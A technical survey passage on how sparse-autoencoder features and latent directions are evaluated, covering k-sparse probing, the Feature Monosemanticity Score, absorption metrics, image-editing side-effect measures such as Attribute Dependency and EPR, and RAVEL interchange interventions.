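*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) developed a way to count the features a concept needs, using k-sparse probes. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use only k neurons or SAE features. If one feature holds the whole concept, the probe does as well with k = 1 as with any larger k.

To choose the k features, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on all the features, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and kept the k with the largest weights. For the letter L, going from one feature to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. For N, no additional feature raised it by as much as 0.01. They count a split whenever an extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, and found that any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.05 worked well. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same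 0.03 rule, and treats a feature as representing a letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4.

The same method works for broader concepts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, includes 35 yes-or-no tasks such as identifying a text's language, its sentiment or the profession of the person it describes. Features are chosen by how much their mean activation differs between the yes and no examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports results on these tasks for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features. Average accuracy was 0.72 with the best single feature and 0.85 with five. On a newer version of the tasks with 113 datasets, it was 0.76 with one feature and 0.80 with five.

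An extra feature can raise a probe's accuracy without representing any of the concept. Suppose a "lawyer" feature is also active on texts about police officers. A probe can give a "police" feature a negative weight to remove these false positives. Accuracy then improves because the probe corrects for the impure "lawyer" feature, even though the concept isn't spread over both features.

Chanin also checked probing against artificial data with known true features. Across 35 SAEs, the accuracy of one-feature probes had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. With 16 features the correlation fell to 0.49, because almost every SAE passed 0.99 accuracy, although their match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probe also sets its own threshold, so its accuracy doesn't fall when a feature is weakly active far too often. Scores also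 vary between runs, so with one-feature probes, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 0.035 on the original tasks for the difference to be reliable, compared with 0.004 on the newer ones.

### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, combine three such measurements in the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). They use a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one feature with a threshold. The procedure for one concept is:

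1. Train a tree on examples with and without the concept, with all features available. The accuracy of its first question alone is the capacity, A₀. This is how well the best single feature detects the concept.
2. Remove that feature, train a new tree, and record the accuracy of its first question, A₁. The local score is 2 × (A₀ − A₁). The factor of 2 is there because accuracy runs from 0.5, for guessing, to 1.
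3. Return to the first tree and record its accuracy Cᵢ as i further features join the first, up to n. The global score is 1 − (1/n) Σ (Cᵢ − A₀), so it falls if the extra features help.

The combined score is

FMS = A₀ × (local + global) / 2

A concept's score is 1 if one feature detects the concept perfectly and no other feature gives any information about it. With several concepts, the final score is the average of their scores.

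Härle and colleagues illustrate this with an SAE that EleutherAI trained on Llama 3 8B. Its capacity was 0.75. The local score was 0.10, which means that removing the best feature lowered accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.70. The global score was 0.79, so the extra features added 0.21 on average. The result is 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) / 2 = 0.33, though they report 0.34, presumably from unrounded values.

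Despite its name, the FMS mostly measures whether a single feature holds the concept. For example, the two L features can be tested on a set of words in which half start with L, equally often in upper and lower case. Each feature correctly classifies all the other words and half the L words, so the capacity is 0.75. Removing one leaves the other with the same accuracy, so the local score is 0. Together they classify every word correctly, so the global score is 0.75. The FMS is then only 0.28, even though both features are perfectly pure. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists FMS alongside the MonoSemanticity score for images as available measures of monosemanticity, but the MonoSemanticity score depends only on what activates a feature and doesn't penalize splitting.

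The scale is also misleading at the bottom, because the FMS is 0.25 rather than 0 when no feature carries any information about the concept. In that case, the capacity is 0.5, the local score is 0, and the global score is 1 because extra features don't help.

### Ordinary and guided SAEs

Härle and colleagues also trained a guided SAE, which reserves one feature for each labelled concept. It is trained to reconstruct the activations and to push each reserved feature towards 1 where its concept is present and towards 0 where it is absent. Using Llama 3 8B, they compared it with an ordinary SAE trained on the same data. They tested 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal information, such as names and telephone numbers.

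| Concept | SAE | Capacity | Local | Global | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity | Guided | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | Guided | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Personal information | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Personal information | Guided | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
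| Average | Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Average | Guided | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The ordinary SAE needed 41 features on average to match the accuracy of the guided SAE's best single feature. For internet addresses, usernames and telephone numbers, it needed more than 750.

The ordinary SAE's FMS of 0.27 is barely above the 0.25 for a missing concept, although its best features were right 70% of the time. The separate columns are more informative than the FMS. The local score of 0.02, for example, means that the second-best feature was only about one percentage point less accurate than the best. This SAE may be an extreme case, since it allowed 2,048 features to be active at once, about ten times the top of the range Karvonen and colleagues call typical. But EleutherAI's SAE did only slightly better.

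The guided SAE has an advantage partly because it learned from the labels that define the test. Its results show that an SAE can concentrate a concept in one feature when trained to, and that the score rises when this happens. Even so, after the reserved feature was removed, another feature still had an accuracy of about 0.71. For toxicity, the second-best feature was active only on swear words and similar terms, which is enough to catch many toxic texts. For Shakespearean style, the third-best feature responded to words such as "shall".

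### The score depends on the negative examples

The FMS can detect impurity only through false positives, so a second concept lowers the score only if it appears among the examples labelled negative. For example, a feature could be active on all toxic text and all Shakespearean text, in an SAE where no other feature carries either concept. On data that contrast toxic with non-toxic modern text, as Härle and colleagues' toxicity data do, this feature would separate the two classes perfectly and its FMS would be 1.

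Now suppose one third of the negative examples are Shakespearean, and half of all examples are toxic. The feature is wrong on one example in six, so its capacity falls to 0.83. Without the feature, accuracy is 0.5, which gives a local score of 0.67. The global score is still 1, so the FMS is 0.69, even though the feature itself has not changed.

The negatives for Shakespearean style are modern versions of the same lines, which controls well for subject matter but would not detect a feature that also responded to legal or biblical English. The personal-information data provide a stricter test, because the negatives for one kind of information include the other 23 kinds as well as ordinary words. But each kind may make up only a small share of the negatives. If last names made up one in 24, a "given name" feature that was active on every last name would lose only about two percentage points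 of accuracy. The guided "given name" feature was weakly active on last names, and activity below the tree's threshold does not reduce accuracy.

### How absorption is measured

Absorption needs its own test, because low recall alone can't show where the concept went. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues first used k-sparse probing to find the main feature, plus any others into which it had split. They then collected the tokens on which all these features were inactive but the linear probe still recognised the letter. On each one, they estimated the effect of setting every other feature to zero. They counted absorption if the feature with the largest effect met two conditions. Its cosine similarity with the probe had to exceed 0.025, and its effect on the model's letter score had to exceed the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

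absorption rate = cases of absorption / tokens on which the probe recognises the letter

"A Is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The paper calls its absorption rate a conservative estimate because the measure ignores partial absorption and cases in which several features absorb the concept together. The measure also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the token's first letter to the position where it will write the answer, so changing the original token has no effect.

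Karvonen and colleagues replaced the zeroing step with a calculation that works at any layer. A feature's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its direction with the probe's. Where the main features contribute less than the full amount in the model's activations,

absorption score = others' contribution / (others' contribution + main features' contribution)

Here "others" means the remaining features with a positive contribution. The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and a token scores 0 if the main features account for all of its activation along the probe direction. If a token's activation along that direction is 10, and the main features contribute 6 and the others 3, the token's score is 3/9, or 0.33. Under the original rate, this token would not count as absorption, because a main feature is active.

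By default, any number of features may contribute to the total of 3. A single feature contributing 3 gives the same score as a hundred contributing 0.03 each, although none of the hundred resembles the "short" feature. Superposition makes many small overlaps likely. With this score, absorption rose as SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, but only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE, a design that learns general and specific features at several levels.

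Chanin's 2026 audit of SAEBench left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one specific fault. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts, but most of what researchers know about absorption still comes from spelling. Jakub Dvořák's blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* compares the contribution-based measure with the zeroing method on another property, whether a word is capitalised. The contribution-based measure detected absorption in 12% of 130 cases, compared with 3% for a random direction. The zeroing method detected none in 727 candidate tokens on Gemma 2 2B and none in 273 on Gemma 2 9B.

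The larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, and zeroing detected absorption for spelling at the same layer, so neither an incapable model nor a broken test explains the zeros. Dvořák suggests that capitalisation is spread over several features, and that a large contribution from one of them doesn't mean the model relies on it. The evidence is thin because it covers only one property and one family of models, and the uncertainty ranges around 12% and 3% slightly overlap. Dvořák's version of the contribution measure also required a single dominant feature, whereas the SAEBench default doesn't, so the default is more likely to count small overlaps that the model may never use.

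## In image models, what else changes when one attribute is edited?

Researchers can't tell what a feature controls from its activations, so they change the feature, generate the image again and compare the two versions. They measure how much the intended attribute changed and how much everything else did.

### Subtracting the overlap between two attributes

Early work on this question used face generators. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version of InterFaceGAN and tested it mainly on Progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN. They generated 500,000 faces and scored each one with a classifier for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they took the latent codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear classifier on 70% of them. All five linear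 classifiers were more than 95% accurate on the remaining codes. On the full range of faces, which includes many ambiguous cases, accuracy was between 75% and 90%.

Shen and colleagues found that adding eyeglasses to a generated face also changed its age and gender. The directions for age and eyeglasses had a cosine similarity of 0.38, and the gender direction had a similarity of 0.49 with age and 0.52 with eyeglasses. The pose and smile directions were almost perpendicular to all the others. The attribute scores of the generated faces were correlated to a similar degree (0.35 for age and eyeglasses). Their explanation is that older men were more likely to wear glasses in the training photographs.

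Their remedy, conditional manipulation, removes the part of one direction that lies along another:

n₁' = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

Let n₁ be the age direction and n₂ the eyeglasses direction, both unit vectors, with a dot product of 0.38. The corrected age direction is n₁ − 0.38n₂. Its dot product with n₂ is 0.38 − 0.38 = 0, so an age edit no longer moves the code along the eyeglasses direction. Its dot product with n₁ is 1 − 0.38² ≈ 0.86, so an edit of the same strength ages the face 14% less.

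To add eyeglasses without changing age or gender, the method subtracts the eyeglasses direction's projection onto the plane that contains the age and gender directions. This leaves 71% of the original movement along the eyeglasses direction. Subtracting 0.38 of the age direction and 0.52 of the gender direction would go too far, because those two directions also overlap with each other. The result would have a dot product of −0.25 with age, so the person would get younger.

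This arithmetic is done on latent codes and may not predict how the images change. The correction worked in sample images from Progressive GAN. In StyleGAN, it worked in Z, the space of random codes, but not in W, the space of codes that the network computes from them. Moving along the age direction in W added eyeglasses to the face, but that direction was almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so there was almost nothing to subtract. Two directions can therefore look independent even though an edit along one changes both attributes, which only a measurement on the images can reveal.

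### Attribute Dependency

Wu and colleagues proposed such a measurement in 2020, along with their analysis of StyleGAN2's style parameters. Attribute Dependency (AD) uses one classifier for the target attribute and others for everything else on a list. The procedure is:

1. Generate 500,000 faces and record the logits of 31 attribute classifiers on each. Compute the standard deviation, σ, of each classifier's logits.
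2. Choose faces with little or none of the target attribute. The researchers ranked all the faces from most to least of the attribute and used the third quarter. They left out the last quarter because those faces were less likely to give realistic edits.
3. Edit each face until the target's logit has moved by a set amount, from 0.25σ to 1σ. A search repeatedly halves the range of possible strengths until the shift is within 0.05σ of the goal.
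4. Record the shift Δlᵢ in the logit of every other attribute i, and divide it by that attribute's own standard deviation σᵢ.

Two averages over the images summarise the result. With k other attributes,

mean-AD = average of (1/k) Σ Δlᵢ/σᵢ

max-AD = average of the largest Δlᵢ/σᵢ

Lower is better for both. The mean measures the overall disturbance, while the maximum detects an edit that leaves most attributes alone but changes one of them a lot.

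As published, these formulas contain no absolute-value signs, although Wu and colleagues describe what they measure as the magnitude of change. Suppose a grey-hair edit shifts three other attributes by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 standard deviations. The average absolute shift is 0.2, but the signed average is only 0.07 because the negative shift cancels half the sum of the other two. The maximum is 0.3 either way. If the last shift were −0.5, the signed maximum would still be 0.3, but the largest absolute shift would be 0.5.

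One of the controls suggests that the researchers used absolute values. They regenerated faces with the same style parameters but different random noise, which altered only fine details of hair, skin and background, and used the resulting logit shifts to estimate the classifiers' noise level. Signed shifts from random noise would largely cancel, so a signed mean-AD would be a poor measure of that noise. Anyone who reuses the metric should state whether they used signed or absolute values.

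AD uses logits because probabilities barely change once a classifier is confident. Raising a logit from 4 to 8 moves the probability only from 0.982 to 0.9997, even if the lipstick has become much stronger. Dividing by σ puts all the classifiers on a common scale, but it doesn't correct a classifier that confuses one attribute with another.

Even a perfect edit would not have an AD of zero, because the attribute list includes black, brown and blond hair as well as grey, and turning black hair grey necessarily lowers the black-hair score. AD is therefore better for comparing methods on the same target than for judging how well a single edit isolates that target.

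### Why edits need equal strength

An edit strength of 3 in W can't be compared with a strength of 3 in a single style channel, because the two spaces use different units. AD avoids this problem by setting the strength of each edit according to how much it changes the target attribute.

If two methods aren't compared at the same edit strength, the weaker edit can seem more precise than it is. Suppose method A shifts the target by 1 standard deviation and the other attributes by an average of 0.20. Method B shifts the target by 0.5 and the others by 0.15. B appears to have smaller side effects, but if they grow in proportion to the target shift, they will reach 0.30 when B matches A's effect on the target. Side effects don't always grow in proportion, so it is safer to measure both methods at several matched strengths than to divide each method's side effects by its target shift.

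A code can also be moved too far. Shen and colleagues found that once a code was more than about 5 units from the boundary between having and lacking an attribute, the face no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one in a million random codes lie that far out, so the generator has had almost no training there. Wu and colleagues note that classifiers give unexpected results on unrealistic faces.

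### What StyleSpace showed

Before editing anything, Wu and colleagues compared three of StyleGAN2's internal spaces using DCI scores, which test for a one-to-one match between dimensions and concepts. One of these spaces, S or StyleSpace, consists of 9,088 style parameters.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z (random code) | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W (second code) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
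| S (style parameters) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W contains almost as much information about the attributes as S does, but S separates the attributes much better. The exact scores depend on the test. A second experiment, with different images and 25 attributes instead of 31, compared S with W+, which gives every layer of the generator its own W code. S scored 0.63 for disentanglement and W+ scored 0.54.

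The search for single controlling channels succeeded for 16 of 26 attributes, and it ranked a working control first for 14 of those 16. Most of the failures involved attributes that go together in the training photographs, such as high cheekbones and smiling. The search also missed a clean control for arched eyebrows and one for bushy eyebrows, both of which a second method found.

This second method measures where in the picture a channel acts. It computes how sensitive each part of the image is to a small change in the channel, then compares the most sensitive area with the regions that a segmentation model labels as hair, mouth and so on. Of the 6,048 channels that act on the generator's image features, 1,871 acted mainly on one type of region. The other 3,040 channels adjust colour, and none had a local effect.

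The researchers then used AD to compare their channels with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace. GANSpace uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which a set of codes varies most, and people then look through the resulting edits to see what each direction does. All three methods could edit gender, grey hair and lipstick. For each attribute, the single style channel had a lower mean-AD than the other two methods at every strength tested. It also had lower max-AD scores. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give exact values.

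The comparison covers only three attributes, each with a clean channel. It can't show how the methods compare on an attribute like "young". Wu and colleagues found no clean single channel for that attribute, so a direction that combines many channels may be the only option.

### Does the face still belong to the same person?

An edit can make a face look like a different person even if every attribute on a list stays the same. To detect this, Wu and colleagues used FaceNet, a face-recognition network that converts each face into a list of numbers. They measured the change in identity as the distance between the lists for the original and edited faces. When the target attribute changed by the same amount, editing style channels changed identity less than the other two methods did. InterFaceGAN's lipstick edits sometimes changed the person noticeably.

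Identity scores need a suitable baseline, because a correct edit may change them too. For example, a recognition network may respond to a new beard or to thirty years of ageing. Real photographs also lose some identity before they are edited, because the researcher first has to find a latent code that reproduces the photograph, and the reproduction is never exact. Wu and colleagues found that the space with the most accurate reproductions, S, gave the least natural edits when they searched it directly.

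### Steerability scores for vision encoders

By 2025, much of this research had moved from GANs to SAE features, including features of vision encoders. An encoder such as CLIP doesn't draw anything, so researchers have to decide what counts as an effect. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used CLIP's own matching of images to words. For each image, CLIP spreads a total probability of 1 over a list of 5,000 words. The researchers set one feature to a very high value and measured how the probabilities changed. Their explanation of the score implies this formula:

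steerability = average over images of Σ (new probability − old probability)²

where the sum runs over all the words. If the old probabilities are tiny and steering moves everything to one word, the score is about 1. If steering spreads the probability evenly over ten words, the score is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, so a feature that promotes nine words equally would pass. Of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 passed, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. A quarter of the SAE's features (roughly 12,000) could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the layer's neurons (192). But each neuron reached more words on average than each feature did.

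The score measures how concentrated a feature's effect is and does not depend on the feature's name, so a feature labelled "dragon" that always produced "carrot" would get a perfect score. A feature that split its effect equally between "carrot" and "organization" would score the same as one that split it equally between two synonyms, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, test whether a feature's name matches its effect on a model's output. They used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and uses CLIP to encode them. They gave it a blank white image, set one SAE feature to a high value and asked it to describe the image in exactly one word. They define steerability as the similarity in meaning between this answer and the name CLIP-Dissect had given the feature.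 LLaVA answered "bread" for a feature named "bread", but "strawberry" for one named "toiletries".

The researchers scored each of the 65,536 features on steerability and on how well its name fitted its activations. Only 18.8% were above average on both, and 36.3% were below average on both. These shares depend on the cut-off. When a feature instead counted as steerable if it beat the average score of CLIP's own neurons, 29.1% were high on both.

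A feature's steerability score may also be a poor predictor of its effect in another model. The researchers compared LLaVA with UnCLIP, an image generator that also takes its image input from CLIP, on 1,329 concepts for which they had trained a dedicated feature in each. The steerability scores had a correlation of only 0.06 between the two models. This may be partly because the models used different versions and layers of CLIP.

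A blank image works well for testing whether a feature produces its concept, but it can't reveal side effects because it contains nothing to preserve. Joseph and colleagues came closer to testing side effects by removing features and checking what CLIP could still do. In one experiment, they wrote a misleading word on each picture, such as "tiger" on a photograph of something else. Setting 495 features associated with such writing to zero raised accuracy on one test set from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points, which is a rough measure of the side effects.

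Another experiment tested whether CLIP could identify gender in CelebA photographs without relying on blond hair. Removing blond-hair features from one middle layer raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1% and slightly raised overall accuracy. Removing neurons chosen in the same way from that layer did not change the worst group's accuracy. The gain is modest, though, and comes from the best layer and the best of several SAEs.

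### The Editing Precision Ratio in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs for image generation, start from random noise and remove it over one or more steps. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, trained an SAE on the activations of diffusion models. They then used CLIP to learn which of its features move a picture towards a named attribute. To score the edits, they proposed the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR):

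EPR = average absolute change in the target's logit / average absolute change in the other logits

If an edit changes the smiling logit by 4 and the others by an average of 1, its EPR is 4. The table shows the results of editing a single SAE feature on 32 face photographs per attribute. "Reconstruction" means passing the photograph through the model with no edit. "Identity" is the similarity between the original and edited faces, as measured by ArcFace, another recognition network. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

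| Attribute | EPR, reconstruction | EPR, best of five other methods | EPR, SAE feature | Identity, SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 0.57 |
| Beard | 0.76 | 2.06 | 2.16 | 0.56 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.39 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.76 |

The SAE feature had the highest EPR for every attribute, but most leads were small. The spread around each average was between 0.6 and 2.3, and with only 32 images, a lead of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. Only the lead for smiling was large enough to be convincing. Reconstruction alone gave an identity similarity of 0.94, so most of the loss of identity came from the edits.

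The reconstruction column also shows a weakness in EPR. If all the classifiers were equally sensitive, a change with no particular target would have an EPR of about 1. Reconstruction's EPR for blond hair was 0.11, so the blond-hair logit moved much less than the others. Unlike AD, EPR doesn't divide each logit by its standard deviation, so scores for different attributes are hard to compare. The smiling edit has a far higher EPR than the blond-hair edit, but it improved on reconstruction less than sevenfold, while the blond-hair edit improved on it about 13-fold.

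EPR also doesn't account for the direction of the change. An edit that made half the people smile more and the other half smile less could score as well as one that made everybody smile.

Because EPR is a ratio, it can fairly compare edits of different strengths only if the intended and unintended changes grow in proportion. He and colleagues found that they did for most attributes when one feature was edited. When several features were edited at once to add a smile, EPR fell as the strength increased. The same method can therefore appear more precise at a gentle setting than at a strong one, and the five other methods ran at their standard settings instead of at matched strengths.

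### Change inside and outside the edited region

Classifiers cover only the attributes they were trained on. Another approach compares the pictures directly. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model to outline the object to be edited, such as a dress, and steers only that part of the image. Inside the outline, SigLIP 2, an image-text model, measures how much better the picture fits a phrase such as "red dress" after steering. Outside it, LPIPS compares the pictures before and after steering through the activations of a vision network, which tracks visible differences better than comparing pixels does. The area outside can change even though steering isn't applied there, because the steered model's later layers pass information between parts of the image.

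The benchmark has 1,000 cases, with 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. The table compares a single SAE feature with two references that use information the feature search doesn't have. The "dense direction" is the difference in activations between the original image and one generated from a prompt describing the desired result. "New prompt" means generating the image again from that prompt.

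| Generator | Edit | Gain inside (× 1,000) | Change outside (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | Single feature, best SAE | 33.4 | 0.166 |
| SANA-Sprint | Dense direction | 38.8 | 0.147 |
| SANA-Sprint | New prompt | 37.9 | 0.393 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Single feature, best SAE | 22.6 | 0.054 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Dense direction | 29.0 | 0.060 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | New prompt | 36.4 | 0.290 |

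On SANA-Sprint, one feature achieved 86% of the dense direction's gain but changed the rest of the picture slightly more than the dense direction did. On Nitro, one feature achieved 78% of the gain and changed the rest slightly less. Generating the image from a new prompt changed the rest of the picture far more in both models.

How the researchers chose the feature also mattered. Searching for features that match "red dress" can return one that responds mainly to dresses. Subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" before the search emphasises the colour. This raised the average gain on SANA-Sprint from 21.8 to 30.6, and every SAE tested improved, but it did not consistently protect the surroundings. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the search selects features by what activates them, while the damage depends on what the feature's direction adds to the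 model.

Edit strength can vary across these comparisons. For each case, the researchers tried several strengths, kept the one with the largest gain inside the outline, and reported the change outside at that strength. In one example, doubling the strength didn't increase the gain but nearly doubled the change outside. Selecting for the largest gain could therefore mean choosing a much more destructive edit for a tiny improvement. Choosing the best of several strengths also favours lucky results, so even an irrelevant feature might show a small gain. A random feature scored in the same way would be a useful baseline.

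Measuring change outside the outline also misses some side effects inside it. If the dress turned red and lost its sleeves, SigLIP 2 might still score the image as a good match for "red dress", and the change outside the outline could be close to zero.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) matches edits by total distortion, the reverse of AD's approach. It steers 296 images towards target prompts at a range of strengths. At each strength, it records the average gain in CLIP's match to the prompt and the average LPIPS distance from the original. It then compares the gains at fixed distances of 0.15 and 0.25. For example, if a method gains 0.02 at a distance of 0.10 and 0.04 at 0.20, its estimated gain at 0.15 is 0.03. Under this stricter comparison, the different SAE designs were too close to separate. The distance covers the whole picture, so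 it includes the wanted change as well as the unwanted ones, and an edit that must alter a large area, such as a new background, will reach the fixed distance quickly.

### When attributes really do go together

The problem of age and eyeglasses also occurs in medical images, where the consequences can be more serious. In *Beyond Target Scores*, Zhou (2026) used diffusion models to edit 240 chest X-rays to increase pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). An X-ray classifier scored the effusion and 14 other findings at each of 20 steps. The benchmark measures drift, the average absolute change in a finding's probability from the original image, and reports the median over the 14 other findings.

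Guiding the model only by the effusion score gave a median drift of 0.46. Adding a penalty for changes in the other findings reduced it to 0.20, and the effusion score still rose almost as steadily. The exact figures are doubtful because the paper reports values of 1.30 and 1.55 for the most affected findings under two other editing methods, and a change in probability can't exceed 1. The penalty also uses the classifier that measures the drift, so some reduction was almost guaranteed.

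As a more independent check, two radiology trainees sorted the edited images by the severity of the effusion. Their order agreed better with the intended one when the penalty was on (a rank correlation of 0.61) than when it was off (0.47), but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The trainees did not judge whether anything else had changed.

The most important findings to include in the penalty were fluid in the lungs, cloudy areas and partial lung collapse, all of which often accompany an effusion. Leaving out fractures made almost no difference. Zhou therefore distinguishes controlling one finding from simulating a disease. Testing whether a diagnostic system responds to the effusion itself requires images in which nothing else changes. But if the goal is to show how a patient's X-ray might look as the disease progresses, some of the other findings should change too, and an edit with no drift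 could be less realistic.

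## In language models, can one attribute be replaced or removed while the others stay?

Researchers can test an edit to a language model by comparing its answers before and after, since there are no images to compare. If an edit is meant to move Paris to Asia, the edited model should say that Paris is in Asia but give the same answers as before about its language and country. Some tests replace an attribute's value this way, while others try to erase the attribute and check what remains.

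### Interchange interventions

Steering by a fixed amount can push a network into a state that no input would produce. An interchange intervention takes the new value from a second input instead:

1. Run the model on a source text, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the feature's value at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on a base text, such as "Paris is in the continent of", and overwrite the feature's value at the last token of "Paris" with the recorded one.
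3. Let the later layers run, and read the answer.

If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the feature carries the continent. The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". If the answer becomes "Japanese", the feature also carries the language.

For a direction d of length one, the swap is

h' = h_base + (d·h_source − d·h_base) × d

Suppose the direction d is (0.6, 0.8), the activations for Paris are (2, 1) and those for Tokyo are (1, 3). Their values along d are 2 and 3, so replacing Paris's value with Tokyo's adds 1 × d and gives (2.6, 1.8). Everything perpendicular to d still comes from Paris. Most tests swap a subspace, which is a set of perpendicular directions replaced at once. Each part of the result comes from a real input, though the combination may not match the activations for any real input.

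### RAVEL

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark from these swaps. It covers 23 attributes of five types of entity:

- cities: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone
- Nobel laureates: field, award year, birth year, country of birth and gender
- verbs: definition, past tense, pronunciation and third-person singular
- physical objects: category, colour, size and texture
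- occupations: duties, industry, workplace and gender bias

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, and kept entities and prompts on which it was usually right. For a feature meant to carry one attribute, they computed three scores:

Cause = share of prompts about that attribute where the answer becomes the source entity's

Iso = share of prompts about another attribute where the answer remains the base entity's, averaged over the other attributes

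Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Copying every neuron's value from Tokyo to Paris should change all the answers, giving a Cause of 1, an Iso of 0 and a Disentangle score, the average of the two, of 0.5. Copying nothing gives a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so Disentangle is also 0.5. A method's Disentangle score is therefore evidence that it separates attributes only if it is above 0.5.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to copy. Principal component analysis (PCA) and an SAE with 16,384 features split the activations into components without using labels, and a linear classifier then selects the relevant ones. An adversarial probe looks for the directions that a linear classifier needs to predict the attribute. Binary masking selects neurons, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace. Both are trained on the swaps themselves, with the source entity's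 answer as the target. Their multi-task versions are also trained to keep the other answers unchanged.

The table gives Disentangle scores averaged over the five entity types, on entities and on prompts held out of training. The last two columns split the result for new cities.

| Method | New entities | New prompts | Cause, new cities | Iso, new cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 0.405 | 0.395 | – | – |
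| PCA | 0.395 | 0.391 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| SAE | 0.486 | 0.468 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Adversarial probe | 0.488 | 0.509 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Binary mask | 0.522 | 0.498 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Binary mask, multi-task | 0.537 | 0.539 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAS | 0.565 | 0.573 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| DAS, multi-task | 0.601 | 0.656 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The full copy scored below 0.5 because roughly a fifth of its answers matched neither entity. Without any intervention, the model would have scored about 0.48, since it already answered about 95% of the prompts correctly. The SAE scored no higher than that because its features changed the target attribute for only 24% of new cities, though they left most other answers unchanged.

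Again, being able to read an attribute accurately did not mean it could be controlled reliably. A linear probe at layer 7 predicted the right continent for 96% of new cities, but swapping the adversarial probe's continent subspace at layer 16 changed the answer to the source city's continent only 21% of the time.

The average can also hide the fact that a method does almost nothing. On new verbs, multi-task DAS had an Iso of 0.90 and a Cause of 0.09, for a Disentangle score of 0.495. Ordinary DAS failed on the past tense in the opposite way, with a Cause of 0.92 and an Iso of 0.12, because it copied nearly everything about the verb. Readers need to see Cause and Iso side by side to tell these failures apart.

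Scores also depend on the layer. For a city's country, multi-task DAS already had a fairly high Cause score at layer 8, but its Iso score was only 0.5 there and rose to 0.8 by layer 16. A poor score at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model never separates two attributes.

### Later results on the same task

RAVEL's SAE was at a disadvantage because a classifier chose its features by how well they predicted the attribute. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) instead trained a mask that picks SAE features by the results of swaps, with half the training examples for Cause and half for Iso. It used three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. A learned subspace combined with a mask scored 0.87, which roughly indicates what is achievable.

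SAEs come closer to that mark than they did in 2024. Chanin measured 0.706 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for an SAE trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. When Chanin repeated the test with new random seeds, the average varied so little that a difference of 0.004 between two single runs was enough to be reliable, while Cause alone required a difference of 0.075. Since the average hardly moved while Cause did, Iso must have moved the other way, so each run reached a slightly different trade-off between changing the target attribute and preserving the others.

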